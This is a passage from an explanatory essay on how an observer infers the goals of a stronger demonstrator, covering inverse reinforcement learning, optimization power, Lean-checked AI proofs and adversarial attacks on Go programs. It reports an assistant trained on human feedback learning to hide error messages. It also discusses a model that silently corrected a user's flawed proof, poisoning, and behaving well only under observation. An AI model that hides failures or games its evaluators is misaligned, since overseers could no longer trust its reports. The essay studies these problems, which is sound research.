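The failure described by Proposition 1 can be useful to a learner that trusts the teacher. If no goal it can express explains her behaviour, it has reason to suspect that it is missing a feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies this idea to a robot arm. The robot estimates how well any goal it can represent explains a person's demonstration or correction, and takes that estimate into account when learning from them. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and distinguish features the robot lacks from features it has learned badly. If a feature is missing, the person teaches it to the robot.

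*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for estimating how much information the observer is missing without identifying what it is. The method gives each recorded sequence of actions a hidden factor that represents everything the observer didn't see, then estimates how much information that factor must carry for the actions to look optimal. A large amount is a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from the data.

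These checks can't find a gap that leaves no trace in the demonstrations. The five-cell teacher's safer but weaker demonstration looks optimal to a learner that values the middle cell, so the learner has no reason to suspect it is missing anything. Her best policy would have given the learner evidence of the gap. A poor fit is also ambiguous, because a teacher's mistakes can cause one too.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an observer reason jointly about a person's concepts and values. The observer might then infer the missing concepts in the same way as the courier's shortcut but, as with the map, it can assign a probability only to concepts it can represent.

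### Choosing which concept to teach

Haug and colleagues instead have the teacher supply the missing concepts. They assume she has to choose from a fixed set of teachable features, because if she could teach any feature, she could reduce the risk to zero in one step by teaching $w^*$ itself, which would amount to telling the learner the reward function. The teachable features might be sensors that someone could install on a robot, or ideas simple enough to explain to a person. Attempts to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero take the same approach.

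Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, works in rounds:

1. The teacher checks whether the learner's true performance is within a chosen distance of her own, and stops if it is.
2. Otherwise she works out how much each teachable feature would lower the teaching risk, and teaches the one that lowers it most.
3. The learner adds that feature to its worldview as a new row of $A$.
4. The learner trains a new policy to match the teacher's feature totals as it now sees them.

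The rounds continue until the teacher stops or reaches a limit on the number of features.

Simulated learners moved around square grids in which each two-by-two block of squares had its own feature. The first experiment used a 20 by 20 grid, which has 100 features. For each of three discount factors, the researchers created 500 learners with random worldviews, five for every number of visible dimensions from 1 to 100. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, as the theory predicts. But many learners did well at a fairly high risk, especially when later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones, because a learner then had time to reach a distant reward even if it couldn't recognise the nearest one. Haug and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is usually too pessimistic.

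This is partly because the risk stays high even when the worldview covers many of the dimensions. A random worldview that covers 50 of 100 dimensions leaves a typical risk of about 0.71, and one that covers 75 leaves about 0.5.

A second experiment tested which features TRGREEDY chose on a 10 by 10 grid with a few very good blocks and a few very bad ones. In 100 runs with learners that started with five random dimensions, the algorithm usually began with one of the two best or two worst of the 25 features.

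They then compared TRGREEDY with two alternatives, again over 100 runs, on the larger grid with 70 random teachable features. TRGREEDY did significantly better than teaching features at random. PERFGREEDY, which simulates the learner's training with every remaining feature and picks whichever gives the best result, did slightly better than TRGREEDY, but it took far longer to run and required the teacher to know how the learner learns. Relative performance, where 0 is the worst possible policy and 1 the best, ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.9 over the 50 rounds of teaching.

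These results show that teaching risk is a sensible guide for choosing features in small artificial worlds. The experiments used no human learners, and the teachers knew nothing that their designers didn't. In the published NIPS reviews of *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018), one reviewer found the experiments unconvincing and suggested more realistic simulators.

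### How much the teacher has to know

Assuming a linear reward is less restrictive than it looks. A feature can be anything, including "the king is safe and the centre is closed", so a complicated reward becomes linear once the list of features contains the right combinations. In the five-cell example, where every cell has its own feature, any reward that depends only on the cell is linear. The hard part is making the list. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) calls it unrealistic to specify in advance every feature that may matter to a person. Newer work still often starts from such a list. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, the robot asks people for more demonstrations when the first ones give too little information about a feature, but that feature must already be on its list of candidates.

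TRGREEDY also needs a teacher who can write down $w^*$. Another of the NIPS reviewers asked how anyone could compute the risk in practice, since people normally use IRL because they don't know $w^*$. The teacher would have to compute it, but a stronger demonstrator may be unable to. AlphaGo, for example, had no list of weights on named features. Its ability to judge positions was spread across its networks and its search.

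The teacher also needs to know how the learner sees the world. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, examined what happens when the teacher has this slightly wrong, using a simulated task of telling moths from butterflies with 160 images and 67 candidate rules. Teaching still worked when the teacher's version of the features was a little off. A wrong estimate of how fast the learner learns was much more harmful in the worst case, and could leave the learner with an error of at least one half. The result on features is only mildly reassuring, because the errors moved each image a short distance in a space that the teacher and learner shared, and the learner could already express the correct rule.

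A teacher can also estimate what the learner has understood by watching it act. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023), the teacher does this by running IRL on the learner's attempts. But the method assumes that the teacher and learner see the same features, so it doesn't give the teacher a way to discover which concepts the learner lacks.

### Whose reward the teacher is teaching

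Teaching risk measures how much of the teacher's reward the learner can't see. Reducing it has no downside when the teacher and learner want the same thing, but when they don't, it makes the learner better at pursuing the teacher's goal instead of its own. Their goals can differ without any ill intent. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) gives the example of a robot that demonstrates how to cook roast chicken to a vegetarian, and describes teachers designed to take the learner's preferences into account.

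A dishonest teacher is harder to deal with, because the learner can't check claims about features it doesn't see. In the five-cell example, a teacher who values cell 1 and a teacher who values cell 5 give demonstrations that look identical to the middle-cell learner. Devidze and colleagues point out that the mathematics of choosing the best examples for a student also describes how an attacker poisons a program's training data.

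A teacher can mislead the learner without intending to. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied AI systems that learn from the judgments of people who see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the user takes a clean screen to mean success, training rewards the assistant for hiding failures. Even if the system's designers know exactly what the user believes on seeing each screen, the user's feedback may leave some differences in reward undetermined. Lang and colleagues call the set of these differences the ambiguity, and it plays much the same role as the kernel of $A$. In the worst case, a system that fits all the feedback can still perform arbitrarily badly on the user's true reward.

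## Inferring goals from results instead of moves

An observer who tries to explain each action goes wrong whenever the action depends on a road, a calculation or a concept the observer doesn't know. Inferring the goal from the result avoids some of these mistakes. For example, if a courier takes a shortcut that isn't on your map, you can still tell which address she wanted once she rings a doorbell.

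### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, made the general argument in a series of blog posts in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence* he imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to do more than guess the best move in each position, so he would predict the same move for either of them. But he believes that Kasparov, not Mr. G, will probably win. He compares this to being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city, when you can't predict a single turn but are nearly certain where you will end up.

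As a program becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who doubted that authors could write characters much cleverer than themselves. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win.

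No one could have predicted all of Deep Blue's moves without being as good at chess as Deep Blue. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky points out that if you knew what a stronger player would do in any position, you could play as well as she does by making the move she would make in yours. You can still predict some of a stronger player's moves, since any beginner can see that Kasparov will recapture a queen. You can also predict AlphaGo's moves by running a second copy of it, because the copy plays as well as AlphaGo does.

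In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to make a related point. He distinguished three ways to predict what it will do: from the physics of its circuits, from the design of its program, or by treating it as an agent that wants to win and asking what the most rational move would be. He called the last approach the intentional stance, and thought it was the only practical one for a good chess computer, which is too complicated for even its designers to trace. But this approach predicts moves only as well as the predictor can find good ones, so against a much stronger computer, you can predict only the result.

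Very few sequences of chess moves beat a grandmaster, whereas nearly every sequence of coin tosses comes out close to half heads. This difference answers a reader who objected, in a discussion under *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, that coins also produce a predictable total from unpredictable tosses, yet aren't intelligent. Yudkowsky imagines replacing Kasparov with a machine that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would have given to Kasparov's moves. You would find the machine exactly as hard to predict as Kasparov, but you would expect it to lose.

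### Measuring a result in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, from the same week, Yudkowsky turns this difference into a number. Rank the possible outcomes from best to worst under a goal $g$, and ask how often you would get something at least as good as the actual outcome $o$ if nobody were aiming for it:

$$\text{bits}_g(o) = -\log_2 P_0(\text{outcome at least as good as } o \text{ under } g)$$

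Here $P_0$ is the baseline probability of each outcome without any steering. Each extra bit halves the probability of doing as well by luck. A hundred coin tosses give between 40 and 60 heads about 96 percent of the time, so a result in that range scores only 0.05 bits.

To infer a goal, the observer scores the same outcome under each candidate goal. Suppose a new director spends a year rearranging a city's bus network in ways you can't follow, and you want to know whether she is trying to shorten waits or save money. In this invented example, only 1 in 1,024 of the timetables the city might otherwise have had would give waits as short as hers, while 1 in 4 would cost as little. The outcome scores 10 bits if she wanted shorter waits and 2 bits if she wanted to save money.

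The odds between the two goals depend on how good she is at her job, so the 8-bit difference doesn't simply mean odds of $2^8$, or 256 to 1. As a simple model, suppose she can pick the best of $N$ timetables drawn at random from the baseline. If a share $q$ of all timetables are at least as good as hers under some goal, the likelihood that she would choose hers is proportional to $N(1-q)^{N-1}$. If the two goals are equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wanted shorter waits stays at 50 percent when $N = 1$, because she has no real choice. It rises to 70 percent when $N = 4$ and about 99 percent when $N = 16$. Someone who could find the cheapest of 16 timetables would rarely end up with one that a quarter of all timetables match or beat on cost. The director's skill therefore makes her result better evidence of what she wanted, unlike the courier's reliability, which made an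 ignorant observer more confident of the wrong address.

Arbital's entry on efficient agents offers a quicker way to rule out goals. An agent is efficient relative to you in some domain if it always achieves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of would. If the director is efficient relative to you and you can see a cheaper way to run the buses, then either minimizing cost wasn't her goal or your plan has a flaw you haven't noticed.

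The score also depends on the baseline. Random legal moves would almost never match AlphaGo's four wins in five games against Lee Sedol, so against that baseline the result scores a very large number of bits. A player exactly as good as Lee would win at least four of five about 19 percent of the time, so against that baseline the same result scores 2.4 bits. For the buses, the baseline has to include things like fuel prices, or the savings from a year of cheap diesel will be mistaken for thrift.

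A high score doesn't prove that there is a goal. Commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* argued about whether a ball rolling downhill is optimising something, and by this measure a ball at the bottom of a valley scores well for lowness. Dennett's approach suggests that giving the ball a goal adds nothing, because physics already predicts what it does. A worse problem is that you can make up a goal that any given outcome satisfies perfectly, such as having exactly this timetable. Like the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described, such a goal would outscore every sensible one. The observer therefore has to decide which goals are plausible before looking at the result.

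Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed a formal relative of this measure in 2024, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It asks how much better you can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. For a repeated choice among $|A|$ actions, a simplified version is

$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log_2 P_\beta(a \mid s, g) - \log_2 \frac{1}{|A|}\right]$$

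where $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy and $P_\beta$ is the Boltzmann prediction for goal $g$ at whatever reliability $\beta$ fits best. An agent that always takes the single best of four actions scores 2 bits per decision. One that can't affect the goal scores 0, however purposeful it looks. But this measure scores decisions, so whoever uses it must know which actions serve the goal. With the shortcut missing from your map, it would mislead you about the courier just as the likelihood over her actions did.

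### Results that don't settle the goal

An observer who judges by results has to wait for them. The relative of the patient whose drug takes a month to work could wait out the month, but waiting is a poor policy if the harm from a bad goal can't be undone. To get an answer sooner, the observer has to evaluate the situation before it is finished. In the middle of a Go game, that means judging who is ahead, and professionals still disagree about who was ahead in game 2.

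A halfway result can be easy to understand and still reveal little about the final goal, because different final goals often require the same intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to acquire resources and protect itself, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this idea as instrumental convergence. Chess players similarly value mobility, meaning pieces that can move to many squares, because it helps with almost any plan. If the bus director spends her first year building up an exceptional cash reserve, the reserve might score 10 bits as a step towards shorter waits and 10 bits as a step towards lower costs, and you would be back at 50 percent for each goal.

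Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021, showing that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open. For example, a traveller might have four equally likely destinations, one directly off the first junction and three beyond a hub. Three of the four destinations take her through the hub, so seeing her there rules out only one. You learn much more when she leaves the hub towards one of the remaining three, because that rules out the other two. However, "most" here refers to a count of reward functions, and the goals that people or programs actually have may not be spread evenly over them.

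A demonstrator may also produce good results under observation as a means to some other goal. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test results were excellent evidence that Volkswagen wanted to pass the test but no evidence that it wanted clean exhaust, and more tests of the same kind would not have shown whether it did. An observer needs results that the demonstrator didn't expect anyone to check, or some reason to think that it behaves the same way when unobserved.

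### Proofs that a computer can check

Inferring goals from results assumes that the observer can tell a good result from a bad one. This is easy in chess, since a beginner can recognise checkmate. It used to be much harder in mathematics, because the only way to check a long proof was for an expert to follow it. Now a proof can be written in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the definitions and from what has already been proved.

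On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Outside mathematicians had not confirmed the proof at the time.

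Most of the collection lacked a formal check. OpenAI counted 300 main results formalised in Lean out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42 percent (Signal Desk, *'Pure insanity'*, 2026). By contrast, all ten results that OpenAI announced from its Astra model in August had Lean proofs (Quartz, 2026). The October collection originally had 722 manuscripts, but OpenAI withdrew three a day after publication because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair the proof (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026).

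Independent checking since then has been slow and patchy. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the majority that haven't been formalised. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University says a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help readers judge its ability, because a list of successes doesn't show how often it succeeds.

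Where a Lean proof does exist, it settles that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions used. A person still has to check that the statement and definitions mean what mathematicians intend, but that is usually a far shorter job than reading the proof. The check doesn't explain why the theorem is true, whether it is new or whether it matters. It also doesn't establish that the accompanying paper is right, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate with a small example. The claim is that

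$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

This is true, but the written proof they supplied uses the wrong factorisation, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives $-1$ at $x = 0$, while $p(0) = 1$. They asked a version of GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$.

Something similar happened with a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the equations can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. One estimate in the paper needs four more derivatives of a function than the result has, and the closest Lean theorem needs five. Another estimate has a different bound in Lean, reached by a different argument. They don't claim that the paper is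 wrong, only that the Lean proof can't be used to confirm the paper's proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a question that no program can always answer. Their result concerns all possible texts, so a mathematician can still compare one paper with one Lean file, but only if they can see the work. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Instead of publishing the 1,147-page proof, it left a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with it.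 Hindustan Times notes that nobody will know how seriously to take the claim until people outside that committee are satisfied.

The polynomial example also shows that a perfect check may reveal little about a program's goal. A program trying to translate the user's argument faithfully should have reported that the factorisation was wrong, while one trying only to produce code that Lean accepts would have done what this one did. If the argument had been correct, both could have returned the same file, and Lean would have accepted it.

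## Telling a deep move from a mistake

An observer who can wait for the end of a game can judge a strange move by the result, but one who has to judge the move when it is played needs another method. AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2, which was sound, looked wrong to professionals, and so did its actual mistakes in game 4, three days later.

Commentators had faced this difficulty since game 1, when An Younggil called AlphaGo's move 80 slack. In *Four More Games*, Kierulf wasn't sure whether to trust An's judgment or the program.

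### Move 78

Lee was behind in game 4 when he played move 78, a wedge between two of AlphaGo's stones. AlphaGo replied badly and resigned after 180 moves. In American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016), Redmond calls the move "really brilliant". The Chinese professional Gu Li reportedly called it divine.

A day later, Redmond had changed his mind. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond went through the variations and was convinced the move "didn't actually work" and had only provoked a fatal mistake. Two other commentators couldn't make it work against the correct reply either, according to a forum thread from the day of the game, apetresc's *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016).

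In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo's analysis supports AlphaGo's move 37, which commentators took for a mistake. It also shows AlphaGo's side keeping a comfortable lead after Lee's move 78, which they called brilliant. So move 37 has held up better than move 78. AI Sensei gives no figures for either game, but its finding on move 78 matches what professionals had worked out by hand.

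AlphaGo's own evaluation did not reveal its mistake at the time. According to Hassabis's tweets, reported in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), AlphaGo made the mistake at move 79, when its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70 percent. The estimate collapsed only around move 87.

In a June 2016 talk at Leiden University, Aja Huang of DeepMind suggested that AlphaGo may have answered move 78 wrongly because the right answer was too deep for its search to find, or because its training set contained too few similar positions. According to notes in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, the newest version answered the move correctly, apparently after a lot more training. Someone in the audience asked how many similar weaknesses AlphaGo's network still had.

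### How much an expert's suspicion is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert flags 60 percent of a player's real errors as suspicious, and also 3 percent of the player's good moves. If the player errs on 1 percent of moves, 1,000 moves contain 10 errors, of which the expert flags 6, and 990 good moves, of which the expert flags about 30. Only 6 of the 36 flagged moves, or 17 percent, are errors. In general, if the player errs on a share $e$ of moves,

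$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.6\,e}{0.6\,e + 0.03\,(1-e)}$$

| How often the player errs | Chance that a flagged move is an error | Chance that an unflagged move is an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 83% | 9% |
| 50% | 95% | 29% |

The expert is equally perceptive in every row, so a flag always multiplies the odds of an error by 20. A flagged move is therefore more likely to be bad than good when the player errs on more than about 5 percent of moves.

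To judge whether a move is a mistake, the expert should use the player's error rate in positions of the same kind. A player might err on 1 percent of moves overall but on half of them in some rare type of position. The expert should usually give this player the benefit of the doubt when a move looks wrong, but almost never in a position of that type, where the expert should also worry about moves that look fine.

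An expert's skill at spotting errors may not carry over to judging a much stronger player, because more of that player's good moves will look odd and more of the errors will be subtle. If the expert flags 20 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the good moves, a flag only doubles the odds that a move is an error. If 1 percent of the player's moves are errors, only about 2 percent of the flagged moves will be errors.

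### Blind spots in superhuman programs

When Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he attributed his win against AlphaGo to a bug. Neowin's *One of the biggest Go players retires* quotes him as saying that Fine Art, a Chinese Go program, hardly ever loses to people, but "when it loses, it loses in a strange way". Later experiments support the idea that a program can be far stronger than any human overall and still make gross errors in certain positions.

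Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network in its own search to predict the replies. They tested it against KataGo running at 4,096 visits per move (roughly the number of positions examined), which they estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. With KataGo at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

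The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large loop of stones, because KataGo misjudges whether an opponent can capture such a group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the group. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's page of game analysis, describes the trap as easy for a human to see and avoid. Elo ratings can't represent these results because they put all players on a single scale, whereas amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

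Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method from the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions of this type, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others by training new attackers against each:

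| Repair | KataGo's or the new program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on hand-picked positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A new program with a different network design, the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

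The repairs helped somewhat. For example, the separately trained attacker won only 4 percent of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. But none of the repairs made a program as hard to trap as a person. People find the different versions of the trap about equally easy to avoid, whereas a network that had learned to handle one version often lost to the next. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program's only opponent misjudges the same positions.

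In August 2026, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said in Lantz's interview *Go lives* that the obvious versions of the trap no longer work on KataGo. That may be true of the known versions, but the December 2023 network had also learned to beat the original attacker, and it then lost 65 percent of its games to a retrained one. Morse believes that KataGo has many other weaknesses. He points out that this one became famous because it is easy to understand, and that others may be much harder to recognise. An expert might therefore not flag those errors.

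A strong program can also lose without revealing a blind spot. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points. Morse says the trap played no part. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game KataGo began a standard sequence of more than 50 moves and Shin played it without error, which settled a quarter of the board while he was still ahead. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin says he still isn't confident he can beat KataGo consistently with that handicap.

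### Ways to check a strange move

An observer can look up how often the player has gone wrong in similar positions, but this requires many past cases with known outcomes. Even 300 checked moves without an error would only make the observer about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. The observer also has to know which positions count as similar. According to DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*, Lee said after game 4 that AlphaGo had more trouble playing Black and that it responded badly to unexpected moves. AlphaGo had played Black only twice in the match, winning once, so there was little evidence for the first suggestion. The second was closer to the cause that Huang later suggested. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about training KataGo on a famous Go problem, lists large-scale fights and unusual shapes as weaknesses of Go programs. These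 categories are more useful to an observer than "KataGo's moves".

A second strong program can check a move, as KataGo did for moves 37 and 78. Suppose it approves 95 percent of good moves and 5 percent of errors, and its mistakes are unrelated to the player's. If the player errs on 1 percent of moves, the program's approval lowers the chance that a flagged move is an error from 17 percent to 1 percent. If the player errs on half of moves, approval lowers that chance only from 95 percent to 51 percent. If the program misjudges the same moves as the player, and so approves 95 percent of the errors too, its approval leaves the chance of error unchanged.

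Go programs share blind spots. The attacker trained only on KataGo also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have used the same trap to beat several more. Searching longer with the same program is an even less independent check, since Wang and colleagues found that KataGo lost most games even with ten million visits.

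You can also play many games from the position, with and without the move, and compare the results, if the players are good enough for the outcome to depend on that move. If the move raises the chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, you'd need roughly 1,500 games with it and 1,500 without it to detect the difference reliably. Using one program for both sides can hide an error, because a program that wrongly treats a group as safe when defending it may also fail to attack it. This method also requires returning to the same position repeatedly, which is possible in Go but not when judging a doctor's prescription for a patient.

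An easier check is to ask what is wrong with the move you expected. Morse studies this way. He might predict that a different move would gain half a point, find that KataGo scores it as a loss of three, then try to work out why. This requires him to follow the line of play, recognise that it ends badly, and assume that the program's analysis isn't misleading. The same question helps test a critic's objection. Those who doubted AlphaGo's move 79 could soon point to a better reply, while the objection to move 37 was a general rule about the fourth line, with no sequence that punished the move. A suspicion deserves more weight when a specific refutation backs it. The lack of a refutation is weaker evidence that the move is sound, because Morse says that strong programs now lose ground mostly through errors worth a fraction of a point, which no short sequence would expose.

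Records of the program's search can also help distinguish a deep move from a mistake. Morse once thought that KataGo, playing against itself, had overlooked a clever move that came about 50 moves later. The person who ran the game checked the data and found that the search had included that move. KataGo had played into the line because it was the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

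### What counts as a mistake

Most of these checks assume that everyone agrees on what the player should achieve. Even in Go, people can mean different things by "mistake". Unlike AlphaGo, KataGo takes the size of the win into account, so it may mark down a move that was good for AlphaGo's goal of winning by any margin. In his third game against KataGo, Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so he gave away about 7 points. Morse thinks he gave up many of them deliberately to simplify the game. Shin's estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 percent.

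The right move can also depend on the opponent. Lee was losing when he played move 78, and a sounder move might only have delayed the loss. KataGo has a handicap mode, trained on games between a version that searches more and one that searches less, which favours moves that a weaker opponent is likely to mishandle. When KataGo played a bizarre third move in its first game against Shin, Shin took it as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him in this way. By Morse's account, he then played too defensively. Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that the move ruined Shin's preparation and shook him so much that he considered asking for a restart. He lost the game. Morse, too, had assumed that the handicap mode was on, but it was off, and he still finds the move hard to explain.

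Shin and Morse knew that KataGo was trying to win, but the courier's goal is uncertain. A route planner set up with B as her destination will mark every efficient turn towards A as an error, and so will a second planner set up the same way.

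## Copying moves without understanding them

A learner can copy a demonstrator's actions without working out what she wants. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network on recorded situations to predict the expert's action in each. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain that this is usually much faster than reinforcement learning, but isn't generally meant to produce a learner better than the expert. It looks well suited to learning from a stronger demonstrator, because the learner never has to judge the moves it copies.

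Suppose you have watched a courier deliver to address A, and now you have your own parcels to take there. If you copy every turn, you take her shortcut and arrive in 3 minutes, even if you don't know it is a shortcut. If you take the right-hand road at the fork, as she did, but forget the rest of her route, you have to rely on your own map, and the trip takes 8 minutes. The left-hand road would have taken 6 minutes. Copying her turn at the fork therefore saves time on average only if you have more than a 40 percent chance of getting the rest right.

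Cloned networks often fail like this. They learn only from situations the expert got into, so one mistake can put them in an unfamiliar situation, where they make more mistakes. In DAgger, a standard remedy, the expert also labels the situations the learner reaches with the actions she would take. But her labels are of limited use if she bases her actions on something the learner can't see.

### The imitation gap

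*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game that has, say, four doors. The first has a combination lock whose code never changes, and opening it gives a reward of 1. The other three open without a code; one gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2 each. The good door changes at random from game to game. The expert knows which door is good and opens it immediately. A learner without that knowledge sees the expert open each unlocked door a third of the time, so it learns to pick one of those three at random.

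On average the learner gets $(2 - 2 - 2)/3$, or about −0.67 per game. With $N$ doors the average is

$$-2 \cdot \frac{N-3}{N-1}$$

which approaches −2 as $N$ grows. A cautious player who enters the code gets 1 every time, and even one who enters a wrong code gets 0. The expert never touches the locked door, so no number of demonstrations would lead the copier to it.

Weihs and colleagues prove that this averaging is general. If $f(S)$ is the learner's view of the true situation $S$, the learner that imitates as closely as possible follows the policy

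$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid S) \;\middle|\; f(S) = o\right]$$

The learner averages the expert's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to it. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the learner's policy and the expert's the imitation gap. The learner loses reward by copying. In the four-door game, it gets 1.67 less per game than it would by entering the code.

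In their second example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of squares, and its goal is at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. A learner that sees only the neighbouring squares should pick a direction, walk until it sees the end, and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the expert's demonstrations contain no searching to copy, so the copier steps left or right at random until it happens to see an end. With ten squares on each side, that takes 81 steps on average, while walking in a straight line would take 9.

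Their remedy, ADVISOR, lets the learner copy in some situations and learn by trial and error in others. A second network tries to imitate the expert using only what the learner sees. The distance $d(s)$ between its action probabilities and the expert's then sets the balance in the training objective:

$$w(s)\,L_{\text{copy}}(s) + (1 - w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}(s), \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}$$

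Here $L_{\text{copy}}$ penalises departures from the expert, $L_{\text{reward}}$ penalises low reward, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the learner stops copying as the distance grows.

In the four-door game with a ten-digit code, pure imitation earned −0.59, close to the predicted −0.67. Trial and error alone earned 0, since it was very unlikely to find the one correct code among 59,049. ADVISOR earned 1, presumably because the learner can copy the correct digits from the expert after choosing the locked door. In simulated homes, ADVISOR's robots reached a given point 88 percent of the time, against 77 percent for imitation alone and 79 percent for trial and error alone. When the robots had to find a type of object instead, ADVISOR succeeded 30 percent of the time, well above the 14 percent for imitation but slightly below the 32 percent for trial and error.

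ADVISOR needs a reward signal, so someone must be able to score the learner's results. If the learner is copying because no one can score them, ADVISOR doesn't help.

### Teachers that have seen the answer

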